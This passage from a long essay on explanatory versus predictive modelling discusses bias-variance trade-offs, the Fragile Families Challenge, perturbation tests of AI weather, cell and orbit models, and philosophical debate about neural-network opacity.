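The two groups also check their work differently. Explanatory modellers ask whether the formula represents the theory and how well it fits the data they already have. They may keep a variable with a statistically insignificant coefficient because the theory requires it. Predictive modellers test the model on data they held back and drop whatever doesn't improve its predictions. Researchers often mix up these standards. In two leading information-systems journals, Shmueli and a colleague found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which included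 proper predictive modelling or testing.

### When the wrong model predicts better

A model's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}.$$

Noise would remain even if someone knew the true formula. Bias comes from using the wrong formula. Estimation variance arises because researchers estimate the coefficients from a limited sample, and another sample would give different estimates. Explanatory modellers try to remove bias, while predictive modellers try to minimise the total error from all three sources and will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

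Suppose a pupil's test score depends on the school's budget and class size, with each extra classmate lowering the score by half a point. Random noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Richer schools have smaller classes, and the part of class size that the budget does not predict has a standard deviation of 2 pupils. A researcher samples one pupil from each of 50 classes.

If she leaves class size out, the average squared bias is $0.5^2 \times 2^2 = 1$. If she includes it, she has to estimate one more coefficient, which adds $10^2/50 = 2$ to the variance. The wrong model therefore predicts better. Her estimate of the class-size effect would typically be off by about 0.7 points, more than the effect itself. With more than 100 pupils, the true model would predict better.

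Shmueli gives the general condition for linear regression. For a single variable, leaving it out improves prediction when

$$\sigma^2 > \beta^2 S,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\beta$ is the variable's true coefficient and $S$ is the sum of squares of the part of the variable that the other features do not predict. This happens when the data are noisy, the effect is small, the features are highly correlated or the sample is small. An education minister who saw that class size made the predictions worse would be wrong to conclude that it has no effect.

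Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who suggest that with unlimited data there may be no significant difference between finding the true structure and predicting well. This holds in the class-size example but not in the farm example, where the best predictive model leaves out fertiliser no matter how many fields the farmer records.

### Effects, outcomes and both together

The statistician Leo Breiman had described a similar split in 2001, between colleagues who assume a simple formula for how nature produces the data and those who use complex algorithms and judge them by their predictions. The blog post *two cultures* (2024) quotes a reply by Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Pearl thinks that Breiman's two cultures are "two styles of descriptive modeling, one interpretable, the other uninterpretable", and that neither is causal. On this view,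 replacing a neural network with a formula that anyone can read makes the model interpretable but doesn't make it causal.

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) classifies research by whether it looks at causes or at how well it predicts outcomes, and by whether it deals with a situation as it is or with one that somebody has changed. The table shows the four combinations, with invented questions about eviction.

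| | Focus on particular features or effects | Focus on predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | *Descriptive*: which kinds of family did landlords evict last year? | *Predictive*: which families will landlords evict next year? |
| Somebody intervenes or conditions change | *Explanatory*: how much does free legal help reduce evictions? | *Integrative*: which families will landlords evict if the city starts to offer free legal help? |

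An analyst who ranks a predictive model's features and then recommends a policy is using a model built for the top right of the table to answer a question from the bottom row.

Hofman and colleagues want more integrative research, which a University of Pennsylvania summary of their paper calls rare. They argue that explanation and prediction each correct a weakness in the other. Explanatory researchers can establish that an effect exists without noticing that it hardly matters, and testing predictions would show how much of the outcome the effect accounts for. Predictive researchers build models that can fail as soon as conditions change, and attention to causes should make those models more robust. Researchers could alternate between the two kinds of modelling, or test a model from one setting in another. Hofman and colleagues also want authors to label their work as one of the four kinds.

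An integrative prediction is a harder test than either of its parts, because it can fail if either the estimated effect or the forecast of everything else is wrong. In society, the outcome also depends on who intervenes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) warns that a model that can reproduce most behaviour may not be good enough to control it, and that modellers must consider the resources and information of whoever intervenes. For example, the effect of legal help may depend on whether a trusted charity or the city's housing office offers it.

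### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a contest to find out how well social scientists can predict outcomes in individual lives. The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study's researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, given vocabulary tests and visited homes.

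The contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit, whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families. The organisers scored the final entries on families whose outcomes no contestant had seen, using

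$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0.

None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well, though many used advanced machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the truth, and when one team was badly wrong about a family, every team was usually wrong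 about it.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare when the outcomes are not equally common: 23 per cent of caregivers had job training, but only 6 per cent of families were evicted. A score of 0.05 is also possible even when a model finds large differences between groups. Suppose a model correctly identified a tenth of all families as having a 22 per cent risk of eviction, and the rest as having a risk of about 4 per cent. Its score would be 0.05, although the first group's risk was five times that of the others.

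The results were embarrassing for a field that had published more than 750 articles using the same data. Salganik and colleagues offer three possible responses. Social scientists could admit that they understand children's lives poorly, deny that prediction measures understanding, or say that current theories are correct but don't explain why lives are so hard to predict.

Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, defends social scientists' existing understanding. They can describe racial differences in school performance, or estimate the effect of education on earnings, without being able to forecast each person's life. For example, if a tutoring programme raises grades by a fifth of a standard deviation and half the children take part, knowing who took part improves the score by only $0.2^2 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. A large trial could still establish that effect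 with confidence, and the programme could be well worth its cost. Garip also argues that even with perfect predictions, researchers would want to know the mechanisms and what an intervention would do.

Poor prediction still limits what a model can explain. If the best model leaves four fifths of the variation in grades unaccounted for, nobody can use it to explain why a particular child did badly. Lists of important features are also harder to trust. In the four-variable regression, every other variable has an importance of exactly zero, while a model with thousands of inputs would spread importance across many of them. The two models predict almost equally well, so their accuracy gives little reason to believe one list over the other.

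### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the best model, and they did not tell the main interviewer which was which. They divide the error into two parts:

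$$E\bigl[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\bigr]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

Irreducible error exists because children with identical records later get different grades, and no algorithm can remove it without different data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with the same record. It was bound to be large here, because even 12,942 yes-or-no questions have far more possible combinations of answers than there have ever been people.

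The interviews suggested where irreducible error comes from. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey the contestants could use, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. A boy called Charles spent one term of online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but his was 1.75. In the survey at age nine, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of the four possible answers, and it could describe either ordinary coolness or a home with physical fights. The interviewers found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

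Bella's case shows that people can explain an outcome afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it, contrary to Hempel's view that explanation and prediction have the same form. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the unexpected grades, and no one knows how Bella would have done if her father had lived.

### Prediction as a goal of social science

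In *Predicting and explaining with machine learning models*, Buchholz and Grote (2023) argue that prediction is also an important goal of social science. They compare two cases from social science with a successful one from natural science. Certain constraints stop machine learning from achieving this goal in social science on its own, so they recommend combining predictive models with explanatory ones, much as Hofman and colleagues do.

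The Challenge gives reasons to agree with them. Accurate predictions would help a city direct support to children who need it. Predictability also measures how rigid a society is, and a score near 1 would have meant that a child's life at nine almost determined her grades at fifteen. Shmueli adds that the best predictive model is a benchmark for theories. If a theory's predictions fall far short of it, the theory is missing something, while if they come close, there may be little left to discover. The four-variable regression came close, but the benchmark holds only for the data behind it. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which ordinary surveys lack, and predicted such outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. They caution that their predictions do not show what connects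 the essays with the outcomes.

### Mistakes that replicate

Psychologists have spent years repeating old experiments to see which results hold up. Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, warns that repetition does not catch every error. If a model has the wrong form, a second study with the same model will tend to give the same wrong answer, and a larger sample will only make researchers more confident in it.

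Psychologists mostly use correlations and linear models, which assume a straight-line relationship and can miss a curve completely. Suppose people perform best under moderate stress and score one point lower when stress is low or high. If the three levels are equally common, the correlation between stress and performance is zero. In a linear regression, stress has a coefficient and a permutation importance of zero. Replications that use the same analysis would seem to confirm that stress doesn't matter.

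A flexible machine-learning model would fit the curve, which is why Vowels recommends such models. They do not help when the assumed causal structure is wrong, for instance if people also become stressed because they perform badly. Vowels expects models that reflect the structure of reality to predict robustly, but notes that robust prediction does not show that a model reflects that structure. An importance score can therefore be wrong because the model misses the shape of a relationship or because it assumes the wrong causal structure. Better predictions on held-out data suggest that a researcher has reduced only the first problem.

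### What people want from an explanation

Another branch of social science studies explanation itself. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other, because Miller thought computer scientists were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the *foil*. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider. If someone asks why it isn't a beetle, the right answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it isn't an octopus, the answer has to be different. People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many, with some bias. They find statistics unsatisfying without the cause behind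 the pattern. Explaining is also social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

Attribution methods already meet some of these wishes. A Shapley value explains why a prediction differs from the average, which serves as the foil, and software that shows only the top three features is selective. But these methods don't identify a cause in the phenomenon itself. Does Miller's review show that scientists need explanations that do?

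Miller's review alone does not establish this, because it mainly covers everyday explanations of particular events, which he distinguishes from the general relationships that scientists explain. Most of his findings concern what listeners ask for and accept, and people can be satisfied with a false story. Their preference for one or two causes even counts against the demand for a full account of how a change spreads. Having almost everything these listeners want, including a foil (the grades she should have got), a single striking cause and a sympathetic teller, does not make Bella's story true.

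In one experiment from the review, Gerstenberg and colleagues studied how people judge causes rather than which explanations they prefer. They showed people two colliding balls and asked what would have happened without the collision. An eye-tracker recorded people's eyes following the path that one ball would have taken. People apparently judge causes by imagining the situation with the cause removed, which resembles a mental intervention. This helps explain why they read an importance score as a causal effect, but it doesn't make that reading correct.

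The finding about foils is more useful to scientists, because a question with a foil is easier to answer. Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that people can explain a contrast completely if they know what differs between the two cases, even if they don't know all the causes of the event. If a farmer asks why one field yielded more than its neighbour, she can ignore the weather, because both fields had the same, and she doesn't need most of the causal graph. But the better field had more fertiliser, more nitrogen in its leaves and more grain on the lorry, and she still has to know which of these differences would have changed the harvest.

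## Do accurate models get the effects of a change right?

A farmer can find out which difference between two fields mattered by changing one of those differences and waiting for the harvest. Researchers can test a trained model in a similar way. They change one input, run the model, and compare the result with what theory predicts or an experiment shows for the same change in the real phenomenon. The farm's model would fail this test because its prediction does not depend on fertiliser.

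Researchers have run such tests on models of the weather and of living cells, and a related test on a model of planetary orbits.

### When prediction would be enough

An AI weather model takes in the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure across the globe and predicts their values some hours later. Users feed the prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models outperform the best physics-based forecasts on many standard measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

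Such a model predicts the same variables that it takes in, so a user can alter one and follow the change to the others. Time also fixes the direction of the arrows, because tomorrow's wind cannot affect today's pressure. Suppose that $x_t$ contains every relevant variable at time $t$, and that the next state is $F(x_t)$ plus independent noise with average zero. Earlier events can then influence $x_{t+1}$ only through $x_t$, so there are no confounders, and

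$$E[x_{t+1} \mid x_t = x] \;=\; F(x) \;=\; E[x_{t+1} \mid do(x_t = x)].$$

A model learns the left-hand side in training, and the right-hand side is the effect of an intervention. Under these assumptions, a perfect predictor would also predict the effects of interventions correctly, even without a causal graph. Real models fall short because their data leave out some relevant variables, and because an intervention may produce a state unlike any in the data, where a good test score does not guarantee accurate predictions.

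### Disturbing the atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried four such interventions on Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They expected the network to fail by letting a local disturbance immediately change the weather everywhere. In the real atmosphere such a disturbance spreads at a limited speed, but nothing in the training imposed that limit on the network.

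They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any actual day. Left alone, the network would change this average state, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f.$$

$N$ is one step of the network, $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere, and $f$ is a steady push used in only one experiment. If $x_t = \bar{x}$ and $f = 0$, the right-hand side equals $\bar{x}$. An undisturbed atmosphere therefore stays the same, and any change comes from the disturbance.

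The hardest experiment created an area of low pressure over the western North Pacific and left the wind and everything else unchanged. Outside the tropics, a low rarely occurs without wind circling it. According to theory, air should first rush towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it blows around the low. After one hour, the network had produced a wind of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and after six it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The low was also filling in. Hakim and Masanam measured its depth by the dip in the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which shrank from 100 metres to 89, 74 and then 58. When they put the low on the equator, where the rotation has little effect on the wind, the air turned more slowly.

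The other experiments also came out as expected. Warming the tropical air by a tenth of a degree per day produced a wind pattern that theorists had worked out decades earlier, and waves that travelled into both hemispheres. A disturbance near Japan grew into a realistic storm in winter conditions and a much weaker one in summer. In the Atlantic, lows deeper than about 5 hectopascals became hurricanes unless the researchers had first removed all the water vapour, while weaker lows died out.

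These results are good evidence that the network gets the direction and rough timing of large disturbances right. They are weaker evidence about size, because Hakim and Masanam compared the results with the literature and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports later tests with harsher changes to AIFS, the AI forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Researchers altered or removed parts of the starting state, even to the point of making it physically unrealistic, and the system still developed wave patterns consistent with its normal forecasts.

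Other models do less well on a simpler test. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) replaced the temperatures in four weather models with the true values and checked whether the other variables improved. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so correct temperatures should help a model correct the heights of its pressure surfaces. The true temperatures cut the error in the 500-hectopascal height by 66 to 82 per cent in Aurora, 41 to 68 per cent in Prithvi WxC and 19 to 40 per cent in FourCastNet V2, depending on latitude. In GraphCast, they increased the error by 53 to 162 per cent at three of the four latitudes. Real measurements would be a harder test, because they contain errors and do not cover every point.

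### Sensitivities with a physical reference

Researchers can calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect a chosen outcome, instead of testing one disturbance at a time. They call these effects *sensitivities*. The software that trains a neural network can calculate all of them in one backward pass. For a physics-based model, researchers need an *adjoint*, a separate program that traces the effects of small changes backwards through the model's equations. A network's sensitivities are a form of feature attribution, so comparing them with an adjoint's results shows whether an attribution that is right about the network is also right about the physics.

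Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the sensitivities of an AI model, a version of FourCastNet, with those of a physics-based model for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. The sensitivities describe how the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depends on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. Those from the AI model and those from an existing adjoint study of the physics-based model both pointed to a narrow band of moist air west of Portugal. When the researchers changed the starting state in the direction of the sensitivities, the AI model's storm became stronger, and the opposite change made it weaker, as in the physics-based model.

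But the surface pressure changed less than it did in the physics-based model. The AI model also linked the storm's winds to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for such a link. The two models had different variables, grids and starting data, so the researchers could compare the two sets of sensitivities only by eye, and any disagreement might have come from those differences.

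*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using a simulated fluid heated from below. The researchers trained four kinds of network on the same simulations and built an adjoint for that simulation. All four networks forecast the fluid well, with average errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps. The researchers then calculated how the temperature in a small region depended on the state of the fluid 20 steps earlier.

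| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average relative error of sensitivities | Average similarity to the adjoint's pattern (1 = same pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The relative error is the size of the difference between the network's sensitivities and the adjoint's, divided by the size of the adjoint's. Setting every sensitivity to zero, as if nothing in the starting state mattered, would give an error of exactly 1. Three of these four accurate networks had an average error above 1. The second-best forecaster had about as large an error in its sensitivities as the worst forecaster.

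Chen and colleagues also changed the starting states by larger amounts and ran the networks forward. The networks responded almost exactly as their sensitivities predicted. The sensitivities therefore described the networks accurately, but they were mostly wrong for the fluid. This is an example of the gap between interpretability and explainability in which researchers can measure both.

Accurate forecasts can even hide a model's errors about the effects of a change. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's sensitivities to adjust its starting states and cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that the method can find errors in ERA5. That may be true, but adjustments chosen to improve GraphCast's forecast could also be compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. To tell which, one would have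 to try the adjusted states in a different model or compare them with independent measurements.

### Very small changes

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow. Today's forecasts start with fairly large errors, which double about once a day, so halving them would extend a useful forecast by about a day. Much smaller errors grow far faster, beginning in storm clouds and spreading to larger scales, so further improvements in measurement would add less and less time. This is the "butterfly effect" in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

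In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig found no sign of the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they repeated the test with six AI models. They ran each model five times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and used ICON, a physics-based model, as the reference. In ICON's most detailed version, the variance of the wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining.

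Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst. The other four models showed some fast growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise in the graphics chips that ran them, not from rain. In two of the four, FourCastNet and the part-physical NeuralGCM, this growth vanished when the researchers switched to ordinary processors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread to larger scales, but the rapid early growth is too weak.

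This failure probably does little harm to daily forecasts, because their starting errors are a thousand times larger than those in the test, and all the models handled error growth realistically at that scale. But it matters to scientists who want to know how far ahead weather is predictable in principle. By Selz and Craig's measure, the limit is 12 to 13 days in ICON, while results from Pangu-Weather and Aurora imply that there is no limit, even though the three models are similarly accurate.

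Selz and Craig blame the training data. ERA5 and similar records differ from the true atmosphere by far more than the tiny changes in the test, so a network cannot learn from them how such changes grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for leaving out fast, small-scale processes. To test this, they trained networks of identical design on different parts of a perfect dataset from a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Those trained on every variable at every step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

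Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It consists of four separately trained networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew nearly as fast as in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The likely explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small-scale processes on the large scale without reproducing their fast-growing errors, so its accuracy comes partly from the missing physics.

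The same researchers trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. This should be close to impossible, because the equations for a fluid with friction become unstable when run backwards in time. On ERA5 data, though, the backward network made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. As in the reversed farm example, the backward network predicts causes from their effects, and good accuracy alone would not reveal this.

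Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that ICON, the reference, is also a model, so a network that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. They also don't claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect, since its errors don't always grow where it rains.

### Switching genes on and off

Cell biologists can compare a model's predictions with real interventions, because they can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and then measure every other gene. A model that predicted the results correctly would save them many experiments. Several groups have built *foundation models* for cells. These are large networks trained on broad data, in this case the gene activity of millions of single cells, and then adapted to particular tasks.

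Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. They used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. One rival was almost embarrassingly simple. It adds up the two separate effects:

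$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activities measured after changing each gene alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If some third gene has activity 5 in untreated cells, 7 after a change to $A$ and 6 after a change to $B$, the formula predicts $7 + 6 - 5 = 8$ after both. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses no data on pairs at all.

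The formula cannot predict interactions, in which the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the third gene in the example reached only 6.5, the two changes would be partly cancelling out, and if it reached 10, they would be reinforcing each other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. A complex model should be most useful for predicting these, but none of the networks did so better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong. For most genes, three of the foundation models each made the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had changed.

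The researchers also tested changes to genes that were never changed in the training data. No deep network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicts the average result of the training experiments. A linear model that had learned about each gene from experiments on a different type of cell worked best. Learning from the millions of untreated cells helped only a little more than using random numbers.

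Other groups have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beats the best deep networks. *Systema* finds that three well-known networks and simple averages perform about equally well across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

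Earlier claims of success depended partly on comparisons with weak alternatives. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven networks and reported that it outperformed the alternatives. For single genes, the network was compared with an older network, a rule that predicts no change, and a method that spreads effects through an inferred gene network, but not with the average result of other experiments.

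The choice of score matters too, since cells may respond to many different changes in similar ways. Suppose each experiment's effects on the genes are the sum of a shared part with variance 4 and an unrelated, experiment-specific part with variance 1. A rule that always predicts the shared part will correlate with the true effects at $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. Despite this high score, the rule gives a biologist no information about how changing one gene differs from changing another. *Systema* proposes a way to evaluate how well models predict effects beyond this shared variation.

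Defenders of foundation models have also looked for scores on which these models do better, and some recent benchmarks report such scores. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing scores that suit the intended use. This is sensible, but a biologist who wants to know what a particular gene does needs a score that rewards predicting the effects specific to that gene. The choice of score is unlikely to explain the failure to predict interactions, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same ranking with other measures. But their study covers only four datasets from a few laboratory cell lines, so models might do better on healthy tissue.

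### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion offers a cleaner test, because the true law is known and simulated data are unlimited. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

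They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, $F = GmM/r^2$, which gives the force between a planet of mass $m$ and a sun of mass $M$ at distance $r$. They gave it the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points on our own solar system's orbits and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented gravity should have needed few examples, but the predictions were poor. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different nonsensical formula. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, a formula that omits the distance between them. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

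The comparison model had an advantage, because a planet's mass cannot be inferred from its path. The planet's acceleration is $F/m = GM/r^2$, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit. To address this, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the first test so that the planet's mass did not matter. In the second test, they gave the network two known forces from each new orbit, so that only the distance varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, but the resulting formula, $m_1/e^r$, was still wrong.

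It is easy to see how a network can predict orbits without the law. For a planet on a circular orbit, each coordinate measured from the sun satisfies

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta \; x_t - x_{t-1},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle the planet moves through in each time step. Three earlier positions are enough to work out $2\cos\theta$, and the rule then predicts the orbit forever, with no mass or force in it. Now suppose the sun's mass suddenly doubled. By Newton's law, the planet would fall into an ellipse whose closest point is a third of the old distance from the sun. The rule would go on predicting the old circle for the next step, and would have nothing to say about why it was wrong.

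Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer could apply Newton's law to a new task. This is slightly different from testing its response to a disturbance, as Hakim and Masanam did with the weather. Vafa and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that the transformer would respond correctly if the sun's mass were doubled, but they did not test this directly.

A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests that the networks instead keep just enough information for their training task. Networks trained to predict moves usually chose legal ones. When the researchers had one reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board that allowed the same next moves.

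Building assumptions into a network may help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the plain transformer failed and also emphasises *inductive biases*, the assumptions that lead a network to prefer some patterns over others.

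### What the training data can account for

Weather models had the most favourable data, because ERA5 records most of the large-scale variables in time order over decades that included natural disturbances. The assumptions under which accurate prediction is enough hold approximately for large weather systems, and the best models responded well to changes in those systems. They failed to reproduce the growth of tiny errors, which depends on processes that ERA5 leaves out.

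Missing training examples can also cause failures. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet on data that included weaker storms but no strong tropical cyclones, and it could not forecast the strongest ones. A network can sometimes make up for such a gap by learning from similar events in other regions, but the record must contain similar events somewhere. A warmer climate will further test this ability. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026), which examines AI climate models, warns in its subtitle that "reproducing the training record does not imply physical consistency".

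The cell models had much less evidence to learn from. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* points out that Geneformer and scGPT, two of the foundation models, first trained on unperturbed cells. Such data show which genes are active together but, as with the two farms, not which gene affects which. This would explain why data from real interventions helped more than data from millions of untreated cells. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks also trained on 162 interventions and still predicted less accurately than simple addition. That number of interventions may be too few for a large network to learn from when each cell has thousands of genes.

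Neither explanation works for the orbits, where the data were plentiful and came straight from Newton's law. The transformer could do the task it was trained on without the law. The data explain the heated fluid results even less well, because four networks learned from the same simulations and only one came close to the right sensitivities. The network's design made the difference, and nobody could have seen that from the forecast errors.

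Pangu-Weather responded correctly to a sudden area of low pressure that hardly ever occurs in nature, but incorrectly to errors far too small for any weather station to detect. A scientist therefore has to test a model on the kind of change she wants to study.

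## Must scientists understand the network itself?

Hakim and Masanam found out how Pangu-Weather responds to a sudden area of low pressure without examining any of its internal calculations, which are too numerous for anyone to follow. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, and it can have hundreds of millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers can look up every weight and still not know how the network reaches its answers. Philosophers call this opacity, and they disagree about whether it stops scientists from understanding the phenomenon that the network predicts.

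### Opacity and missing evidence

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, holds scientists back more than opacity does. Her first example is a model anyone can follow.

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could make a city racially segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin stands for a person who wants at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be of their own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours needs at least three of its own kind. Dissatisfied coins move to the nearest empty square until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though each person would have been content to be in a minority in their neighbourhood.

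Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Whether it explains segregation in a real city depends on why people there move. Researchers found some limited evidence for Schelling's mechanism in the early 1990s. If they had found instead that institutional racism caused all segregation, the same model would have explained none of it. Running the model with coins or on a computer also makes no difference to what it explains. Similarly, a climate scientist whose model needs the factorial $7! = 7 \times 6 \times \dots \times 1$ does not have to know which method the computer uses to calculate it.

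Sullivan accepts that people could learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks the developers of a neural network know more. They know how they trained and tested it, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one, *deep patient*, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models did. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Yet it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient was tested reveals little about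 them. If they were right, the network was partly predicting disease from doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. Sullivan recommends more statistical models, clinical trials and studies that follow patients for years to find out why certain records go with certain diseases.

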